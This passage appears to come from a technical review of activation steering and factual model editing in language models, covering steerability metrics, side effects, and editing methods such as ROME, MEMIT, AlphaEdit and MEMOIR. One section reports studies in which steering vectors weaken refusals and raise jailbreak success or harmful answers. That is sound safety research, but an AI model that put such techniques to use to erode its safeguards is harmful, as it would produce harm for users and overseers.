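|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | +.350 | +.350 | +.004 |
| Arithmetic | +.130 | +.130 | +.113 |
| Geography | +.084 | +.084 | +.034 |

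The layer selected using the probe was useless for steering on sequences but nearly as good as the best layer for arithmetic. The logit lens indicated the right layer each time, but only because Billa excluded the final layer, where the lens is unreliable. If Billa had included it, the lens would have indicated a layer for geography where steering had almost no effect.

The lens works here because it uses the same matrix that turns the steered activation into an answer. Multiplying the steering vector by this matrix gives each token a score, and a high score for "November" suggests that adding the vector will make the model more likely to write "November". Lens accuracy and steering effect both tend to rise with depth, which explains part of their correlation, but a correlation of .51 remained after Billa controlled for depth.

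Billa's best layers were 22 to 24 out of 26, later than the range that Wang and colleagues recommend. A vector meant to replace London with Paris had no effect at the middle layer, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The two studies changed different things. Adding a vector near the output can make one word more likely, but a change of tone throughout an answer probably has to be made early enough for later layers to act on it. Panickssery and colleagues steered behaviours in Llama 2 most effectively even earlier in the network.

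For some concepts, ordinary detection is a good guide to where to steer. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Across the eight layers where Billa also steered, this separation correlated with the steering effect at .945. But the direction also separated up to 88% of prompts in the first three layers, where steering didn't make the model more likely to comply.

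Operators can avoid the problem by measuring the steering effect at every layer, but this takes a lot of computation. The sweep of Qwen's 28 layers required generating 16,800 texts. Billa estimates that the logit lens needs about a thirtieth of the computation of a full search in a 32-layer model, but has tested it mainly on single-token answers.

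## When do steering vectors work, and what else do they change?

Even at a well-chosen layer, a steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others. Researchers measure its effect as steerability, which is how much a behaviour changes per unit of steering strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced the usual definition. It applies to questions with two answers, one of which matches the behaviour, and starts from the model's preference for that answer:

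m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

They measured m at seven strengths λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, it equals

s = Σ λ·m(λ) / Σ λ²

With a slope of 1, raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7. With a negative slope, raising the strength lowers those odds, which is the opposite of what the operator wants.

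The average slope can be positive even when the slopes for some questions are negative. If five questions have slopes of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −1, the average is 1, but the vector makes the matching answer less likely on two of them.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues built vectors with contrastive activation addition (CAA) for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes, and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, the paper's term for inputs with a negative slope. Some datasets split into two clusters, one of which responded much better than the other.

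Part of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had randomised which letter marked the matching answer, but some behaviours were still easier to steer when the matching answer was (A) and others when it was (B). Most were also easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". Balancing the training examples can't remove this bias, because it comes from how the model responds to the vector.

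The vectors transferred fairly well to new prompts. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and compared steerability with and without them. The rank correlation across datasets was .89 for Llama and .69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average with the new prompts. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because operators often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

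Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem in 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering shifted about a third of all samples the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures count any negative shift, however small, so the model's final answer changes less often.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Raising the strength to 8 almost always shifted the logits, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic.

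### Other methods and newer models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested whether steering results hold for models the original papers had not covered. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They did not test CAA, but two of their three methods also use vectors, which replace worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads while the model reads examples of a task, such as naming antonyms. The operator adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer after the model has read such examples, and it replaces the activation in a new prompt.

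The table shows how often each method recovered a given share of the accuracy the same model reached with five examples in its prompt. Each case is one model tested on one of 11 tasks.

| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of cases | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
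| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These rates are optimistic because the researchers used whichever settings scored best. Their third method, DoLa, adjusts the output by comparing the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. It raised the original LLaMA-7B's MC1 score on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%, but most other models gained nothing and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern in the models' architectures that would explain the failures.

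Success rates are also low when models write freely. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers with Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. An answer counted as a success if it expressed the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently. Between 11% and 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures appear to average over all the steering strengths tried, including many that were too weak or too strong, so tuning the strength should raise the success rate.

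Success also varied with the kind of concept. Steering toward formatting concepts, such as using emojis or capital letters, succeeded only 7% to 15% of the time. Steering toward behaviors such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning succeeded 13% to 30% of the time, and steering toward personas and topics succeeded almost as often. The best steering strength differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

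### Predicting success from the contrast pairs

An operator can always compute a difference in means, but if the individual differences point in many different directions, they mostly cancel and the average may not represent the behaviour at all.

Braun and colleagues found that datasets whose pair differences agreed more had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable samples. Steering also worked better where the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering vector. Prompt type mattered less, and none of the seven they compared clearly outperformed the others. The types differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, an instruction or worked examples. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours.

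Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this idea on newer models with two formulas. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and let v be the average of these differences. Mean alignment is the average cosine similarity between the two:

A = (1/n) Σ (v · dᵢ) / (|v| |dᵢ|)

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the squared length of v with the spread within each class:

SNR = |v|² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

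Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations, and tr, the trace, adds up the variances in all dimensions.

The three worked pairs from the section on activation addition have differences (2, 0), (3, 0) and (1, −1), whose mean is v = (2, −1/3). Their cosine similarities to v are 0.986, 0.986 and 0.814, so the mean alignment is about 0.93. The population variances in the two coordinates are 0.67 and 0.67 for the positive activations and 0 and 1.56 for the negative ones, for a total of 2.89. Since |v|² is 4.11, the ratio is 4.11/2.89 ≈ 1.42.

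If one question shifts both of its activations by the same amount, the shift cancels in dᵢ and leaves the mean alignment unchanged, but it counts as noise in the signal-to-noise ratio.

Bhattarai and Alhanai computed both measures for 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, at each layer of six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and the other half to measure steerability. Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, accounting for about 58% of the variance. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Mean alignment correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

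The correlation was still 0.74 with the differences between datasets removed, so the ratio may also help an operator choose a layer. But the corresponding rank correlation was only 0.56, so the ratio may be better at picking out the few layers that steer very well than at ordering the rest.

### Why the ratio might work

Nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour in a real model, so Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known direction. Each activation was the sum of the target feature and a random selection of other features, with more of the target in the positive examples on average. The cosine similarity between the recovered vector and the true direction had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of other features present (−0.33) and unrelated to how much their directions overlapped.

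A short calculation shows why. If the noise in the examples is independent, averaging n pairs leaves a random error in v with a squared length of about (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)/n. The cosine similarity to the true direction is then roughly

√(1 − 1/(n · SNR))

With 400 pairs, as in the experiment, a ratio of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 0.87, and a ratio of 0.1 gives 0.99.

In the artificial data, though, only the target differed consistently between the two classes, and the rest was random noise. In real data, a second consistent difference, such as length, would raise the ratio while turning the vector away from the target. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ratio detects this kind of error.

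Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their evidence is correlational and that an unknown third factor could cause both separation and steerability. They tested only CAA on multiple-choice questions and did not check fluency. Because their measures describe a whole dataset, they don't identify which inputs the vector will steer the wrong way. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues from a mathematical model of overlapping concepts that the difference vector alone can't determine even the sign of the steering effect.

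### Does steering weaken in larger models?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They steered one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose the refusing answer. The effect shrank with size, and they summarised it as

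y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is apparently the number of weights in billions. The formula gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion. With three constants fitted to three models, it describes these results but is weak evidence for a general law.

The researchers suggest that the additional computation in larger models overwhelms the vector's effect. They did not test whether stronger vectors or steering at several layers at once would restore it. In all three models, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it, perhaps because training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal.

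Other results don't show that steering generally works less well in larger models. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion weights. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both of their models (rank correlation .77), although one was twice the size of the other. *What Can We Actually Steer?* cites research in which larger models were not necessarily more steerable, and some behaviours were easier to steer in one direction than the other.

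In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer 67 behaviours in each of three models. Their vectors reliably changed 52 behaviours in both Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. In these models, whether steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the model's size.

### More than one vector can work

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector's effect on behaviour can't show whether it is the model's own direction for that behaviour. Adding a vector v with a small strength α changes the output logits by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some nonzero vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then v plus any multiple of u produces the same output to this approximation.

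The proof works only if such a u exists. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation dimension, so in most models it has far more rows than columns, and there may be no exact solution for u. J also changes with the prompt. More plausibly, many directions have almost no effect, which would still make many vectors hard to tell apart.

Their experiments support this only weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they added random perpendicular vectors of length one to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality. The measured trait changed by a negligible 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, but little should have changed anyway if the steering vector was much longer than the added one. In another test, two sentiment vectors for Llama had similar effects although they pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). The simplest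 explanation is that neither changed the sentiment much.

Braun and colleagues found that seven prompt types produced steering vectors with similar effects on average, even though the cosine similarity between two vectors built from the same samples was sometimes as low as 0.07.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared the function vector for a task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the task's vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and the others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, three of the comparison vectors reached 0.61 to 0.67, more than the task's vector at 0.54, although a random vector reached only 0.18. A second test kept the task the same but reassigned the answer labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse. This suggests that the vector promoted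 particular output words instead of making the model perform the task.

### Why too much strength ruins the text

As steering strength increases, failures change from too little effect to too much. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose and then fell in every model. A model steered too strongly towards emojis answered "What is machine learning?" with only a string of emojis.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this with a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and receives the vector just before the output. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. Steering with a difference in means then gives

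p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · e^(αM(z))

where p₀ is the probability without steering. The tokens compete for a total probability of one, so a token gains only while its M is above the current weighted average. As α grows, this average approaches the highest M of all, and every token below that maximum eventually loses probability.

For example, suppose an operator steers towards weddings and only three next words are possible.

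| Next word | M | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bride | 2 | 1% | 26% | 84% | 98% |
| church | 1 | 9% | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| office | 0 | 90% | 43% | 3% | under 1% |

Moderate steering strength makes both wedding words more likely. At high strength, "bride" takes probability even from "church", and a model that gives one word such a high probability will repeat it regardless of context.

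The simplified model unrealistically assumes that each context contains a single concept, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found similar patterns in eleven language models. The steering strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so no single value of α suits every input. Their paper also cites a study in which strong steering reduced performance by roughly as much as halving pre-training compute.

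### Changes in other behaviours

Steering also has side effects even when the text stays fluent. Ong and colleagues limited each vector to strengths that did not degrade the text, then had another model score the answers on all 67 behaviours. They used six sets of prompts, including coding, emotional support and borderline harmful requests. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

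Many vectors made answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the vectors' effects. Someone who steers for one trait may therefore mostly notice a change in how much the model explains.

Steering effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry. The best variant of this measure explained only 23% of the variance. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict whether it would weaken refusals.

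*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety for a wide range of methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. At low strength some other scores improved, but steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains. This suggests that the concepts overlap, since a general disturbance should do similar damage in both directions.

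Prompts in another language often made the side effects worse. Yang and colleagues built their vectors with English examples and tested them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. Most methods still produced the intended concept, but 11 of the 13 reduced the relevance of the answers more than they did in English.

### Weakened refusals and broader misalignment

Steering can make a model less safe even when the operator's aim has nothing to do with safety. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found this. In one, random vectors and sparse autoencoder features made models comply with more harmful requests. In another, vectors meant to prevent needless refusals or to enforce an output format made jailbreaks succeed more often.

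Their own experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of unsafe material makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They derived a vector from a version of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned to write insecure code, and used it to steer the original model. Without steering, the original model almost never gave harmful answers to the test requests. With steering, it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, and more often overall than the fine-tuned version. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also increased harmful answers. The effect appeared in several model families, but its severity varied widely. It grew with steering strength at first, then declined as the text became incoherent.

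Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the experiment mainly shows that steering weakened refusals across many subjects. It provides less evidence about whether a steered model would volunteer harmful advice in ordinary conversation. The vector also came from a model that had learned something unsafe, and a vector from harmless contrast pairs may not have the same effect. Cao and colleagues note that an earlier study of other kinds of vectors found little spread between domains.

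### Remedies

Choosing the steering strength separately for each prompt can reduce these problems. Fan and colleagues let the steered model write a few tokens, ran the unsteered model on the same text, and compared the activations. A small classifier used this comparison to predict whether the full answer would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. On concepts it had not seen in training, its F1 score averaged about 0.7 over the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect. Using the classifier to search for a good strength gave nearly the best possible success rate while generating only a small fraction of the text that a full search needs.

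Another approach uses the activation to decide when to steer. Activation capping, described earlier, steers only when a model drifts too far from its assistant persona. The PSR method, which Yang and colleagues included in their comparison, learns a direction together with a gate that sets the steering strength for each token. The table compares PSR with an ungated difference in means on Gemma-2-2B. Scores range from 0 to 2, and each method uses the strength that gave it the best overall score.

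| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Gated steering at all layers expressed the concept about four times as strongly and reduced fluency much less, but its answers were less relevant to the prompt. The gate probably explains only part of the improvement, because PSR also learns its direction by training, and Yang and colleagues found that trained methods generally balance benefits and side effects better. At a single layer, PSR reduced relevance and fluency in English more than the difference in means did, but reduced them less for each point gained in concept expression.

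Operators can also try to predict side effects before they steer. Ong and colleagues trained a linear probe for each behaviour and used unsteered text to learn a map from changes at one layer to changes at a later one. They then passed a steering vector through this map and applied the probes to the result. For the larger side effects it flagged, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. The size of an effect depended mostly on the affected behaviour, since some behaviours shift easily whichever vector the operator adds.

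## What goes wrong after facts are edited?

The CounterFact scores of ROME and MEMIT capture little of the damage that editing can do, because they mostly measure whether a model prefers the new answer and keeps its answers about similar subjects unchanged. More problems appear when the model must reason from the new fact or write out its answer in full, and when edits accumulate.

### One edit and its consequences

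Suppose an operator uses ROME to edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, then asks which country the tower is in. The answer should now be Italy. But the model may have learned "France" as a separate fact about the tower, which the edit doesn't change. The model could also infer the country from the city, but this only works if "Rome" emerges early enough for later layers to look up its country. ROME optimizes the new value to make the word "Rome" probable, not "Italy". The edited model can therefore place the tower in Rome in one answer and in France in the next.

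Researchers call an edit's consequences for related facts ripple effects. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) gives the example of updating a model with a country's new president. When asked where the country's president was born, the edited model should give the new president's birthplace.

Some edits fail even when the test requires no reasoning. Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with questions from zsRE and then had it complete sentences about the same facts. In about 70% of cases, the completion didn't contain the new answer. After one edit set Martha Neumark's year of birth to 1904, the model gave that year when asked, but it continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

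It isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, imagine editing a model to say that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, was basketball's most valuable player in 1998. This could imply either that Jordan's team missed the finals or that Miller played for that team. Tests of ripple effects therefore need questions with a definite answer.

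*COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 such questions built from Wikidata, nearly all with three or more steps. One asks which filming locations *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* share. The edit adds San Francisco and New York to the locations of *Christine*, so the right answer changes from Los Angeles alone to both Los Angeles and San Francisco. The score averages the share of new answers the model adds and the share of unchanged answers it keeps.

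Cheng and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT with methods that don't change the model's weights. One of these, MeLLo, stores the new facts as text, has the model split a question into simpler ones, and puts the relevant fact in the prompt.

| Model and method | 1 edit (%) | 100 edits (%) | 3,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 29 | 24 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MeLLo | 16 | 14 | 11 |
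| Llama-3.1-8B, ROME | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MeLLo | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MeLLo | 47 | 41 | 36 |

MEMIT's steady score on Llama is less impressive than it looks, because with one edit the model kept 33% of the unchanged answers but added only 5% of the new ones. On a smaller Qwen model (3 billion weights), MEMIT scored 22% and MeLLo 4%, but Cheng and colleagues found that the edited model tended to repeat the new information in reply to any related question, which inflated MEMIT's score.

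MeLLo depends on how well the model follows instructions, which probably explains the much better result with GPT-3.5. It also skipped steps that its worked examples didn't show, such as finding the places that two lists share. On GPT-4o-mini, the better of two prompting methods scored 39%. ROME and MEMIT can't be run on either GPT model for comparison, because outsiders can't access the weights. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so these scores probably understate how well supplying facts in the prompt now works.

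### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

Gupta and colleagues studied what happens as edits accumulate. They used ROME to make CounterFact edits one at a time in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random samples of 1,000 facts. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit should have affected another.

At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, its answers about neighbouring subjects got worse, and its scores on four standard language tasks declined. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly lost almost all the earlier edits, failed the language tasks, and became harder to edit.

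When Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-J one fact at a time with MEMIT instead of ROME, the model lasted longer. It forgot roughly a third as many facts and collapsed after about 1,400 edits, though some of the edits had never worked. GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its general collapse.

Gupta and colleagues traced ROME's collapse to individual edits, which they call disabling edits. A disabling edit ruined the model even when it was the first edit made. On average, it moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as a normal edit did. MEMIT had no disabling edits, since the edit that triggered its collapse was harmless when made first.

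The gradual phase needs a different explanation. Each edit moved the edited layer further from its original weights, while the rest of the network stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the layer eventually becomes incompatible with the others. ROME's formula also doesn't protect earlier edits, because it estimates the keys to preserve from Wikipedia text.

Including earlier edits in the knowledge to be preserved seems to help a lot. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made this change to MEMIT and used it to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100. The edited model still gave the new answer to 98% of the edited prompts. Batching probably helped too, since MEMIT does much worse with one edit at a time.

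### Distorted representations

Nishi and colleagues looked in the model's activations for the cause of the damage. They trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three circular orders. In each order, the model learned which entity lies one to four places away in either direction. These relations depend on each other, so a false claim about an entity's nearest neighbour also contradicts facts about entities further away.

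The trained model's activations reproduced the circles. Editing a fact with ROME distorted the circles and sometimes made them disappear, and the model got worse at recalling and combining other facts. The distortion was larger when the edit moved an entity further around its circle. Nishi and colleagues saw similar effects in pretrained Llama and Mamba models, which arrange the days of the week in a circle.

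This could explain how one false fact harms seemingly unrelated knowledge. It also fits the drift in the weights, since a layer that has moved far from its original state will distort activations too. But the evidence linking the distortion to the loss of ability is mainly correlational, and the clearest evidence comes from a tiny model trained on unusually regular data.

### r-ROME corrects the formula

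The disabling edits have a simpler cause, a mismatch between averaged and unaveraged keys in ROME's released code. ROME divides its update by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, which is always positive if both k's are the same key but can be close to zero if they differ.

In the earlier example with C = diag(4, 1) and k = (1, 1), the divisor is 1.25. If the second key were (1, −0.2), the divisor would be 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, and the same gap would produce an update 25 times as large. r-ROME avoids this by using the same version of the key throughout.

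*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, for all its ROME experiments. After a single edit, r-ROME scored 99.6% on zsRE questions in Llama-3-8B under the usual test. After 1,000 sequential edits on another dataset, it scored between 3% and 11% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. So although the correction removes an avoidable cause of sudden collapse, it doesn't make ROME suitable for long sequences of edits.

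### AlphaEdit and the null space

ROME and MEMIT try to keep the disturbance to stored facts small. *AlphaEdit* (2024) allows only updates that leave the preserved facts exactly as they were. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to preserve. An update Δ has no effect on them if ΔK₀ = 0, because then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, set out how the method finds such updates:

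1. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ and split it into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a number (eigenvalue) that measures how strongly the preserved keys use it.
2. Put the directions whose eigenvalues are numerically zero into the columns of a matrix U₀. They span the null space, which the preserved keys leave unused.
3. Form the projector P = U₀U₀ᵀ, which removes everything outside the null space. Since PK₀ = 0, any update of the form ΔP leaves the preserved keys' outputs unchanged.
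4. Choose Δ to minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values, and K_p contains the keys of earlier edits. The first term makes the new edits work, the second protects earlier ones, and the third keeps the update small. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the final update is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

Suppose, in two dimensions, that all preserved keys lie along the first axis. Then P = diag(0, 1), so the edit can act only on the second axis. To make the identity matrix return (1, 3) for the key (1, 1), with λ close to zero, the method changes W to a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). The preserved key (1, 0) still returns (1, 0), whereas ROME's update in the earlier example changed its output to (1, 0.4). But the output for (0, 1) triples, so the edit applies at full strength to any fact that uses the second axis and was missing from the sample.

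Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original experiments with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, and added newer models.

| Model | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity before (%) | Specificity after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 60.0 |

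The results for the first three models match the original paper closely. Specificity fell by 8 to 25 points, even though the method is designed to preserve other facts. Its guarantee is proven only for the sampled keys, and the keys of neighbouring subjects in CounterFact evidently extend into the null space.

The null space is also finite, and every edit uses some of it. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 and degraded after about 5,000. Long sequences of edits also lowered the models' scores on general reading and reasoning tests and disrupted their refusals of unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to assumptions about architecture that these newer models don't meet.

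### MEMOIR adds a separate memory

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, leave the original matrix W₀ alone and store edits in a second matrix of the same size, W_m, which starts at zero. If a is the vector entering the MLP's second matrix, the edited layer returns

W₀a + W_m(M(a) ⊙ a)

M(a) is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In LLaMA-3, the mask keeps 4,096 of the 14,336 entries, so each edit changes only the matching columns of W_m. MEMOIR chooses which entries to keep by finding the largest entries of the prompt's average activation and applying a fixed permutation to their positions. Similar prompts get similar masks, and the permutation spreads edits across columns that would otherwise be little used.

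MEMOIR saves the mask of every edited prompt. When a new prompt arrives, it finds the saved mask that overlaps most with the new prompt's mask. If the overlap is large enough, the layer uses that saved mask. Otherwise the layer switches W_m off, and the model behaves as it did before editing. Without this matching step, the score on unrelated questions after 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 68%.

The masks only partly separate the edits. Each covers 29% of the columns, so two unrelated masks will share about 29% of their columns by chance. Even so, forgetting was slow when Wang and colleagues edited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with zsRE questions, one at a time, and measured success on the edited prompts.

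| Method | 1 edit (%) | 100 edits (%) | 1,000 edits (%) | 7,000 edits (%) | 15,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99 | 8 | 3 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 99 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 98 | 91 | 84 | 2 | 2 |
| MEMOIR | 100 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 87 |

After 15,000 edits, MEMOIR also scored 78% on paraphrases and 98% on unrelated questions. On Mistral-7B, which Wang and colleagues tested with up to 1,000 edits, MEMOIR scored 94% on the edited prompts. The comparison puts MEMIT and AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because both can edit in batches. Unlike direct weight editing, MEMOIR needs extra code and a growing list of masks whenever the model runs.

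MEMOIR's edits carry over less well to more complex text. In a test on such text with GPT-J and 75 edits, it scored 38%, compared with 27% for AlphaEdit and 21% for the unedited model.

### Scores when the model writes freely

Many editing tests use teacher forcing, which means they give the model part of the correct answer. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test supplies "Wilhelm" before checking whether the model predicts "Conrad", even if the model would have started with another name. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have written next.

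Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time. They used single edits to Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a dataset they built from three question-answering benchmarks. In the table, FT-M is a fine-tuning method and WISE stores edits in a separate memory. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | FT-M (%) | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | WISE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
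| Usual editing test | 100 | 99 | 97 | 91 |
| Task instructions before the question | 94 | 93 | 91 | 84 |
| No teacher forcing | 80 | 85 | 79 | 59 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75 | 78 | 70 | 48 |
| The model decides when to stop | 53 | 56 | 53 | 11 |

The last change lowered every method's score by 17 to 38 points. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One correctly named the physicist Röntgen, then kept repeating the name. Some of the drop therefore occurred because models failed to stop, rather than because they failed to learn the fact, but a user would still see a bad answer.

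The paper's best-known figure is an average success rate of 38.5% for six methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Two memory methods, at 1% and 22%, lower that average, while ROME reached 59% and MEMIT 55%. Success rates were lower when edits were made in sequence. After 1,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, all three models tested answered at most 0.2% of the questions correctly, while FT-M averaged 41%.

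WISE's success rate on zsRE questions in Llama-3-8B fell from 86% to 9% when the model wrote freely. MEMOIR uses the same metrics as WISE, so its scores may be inflated in the same way.

### Do edits work as shortcuts?

A model edited to treat English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu and colleagues tested nine editors on such negated prompts. They also made edits with negated statements and tested those on positive prompts. In a third test, they asked the edited models to judge whether the new statement was true or false. The table shows their results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 edits. The first three columns give the share of prompts completed with the edit's target, such as "English", so lower numbers are better in the second and third.

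| Dataset | Positive edit, positive prompt (%) | Positive edit, negated prompt (%) | Negated edit, positive prompt (%) | New statement judged true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98 | 69 | 82 | 65 |
| zsRE | 96 | 87 | 84 | 64 |
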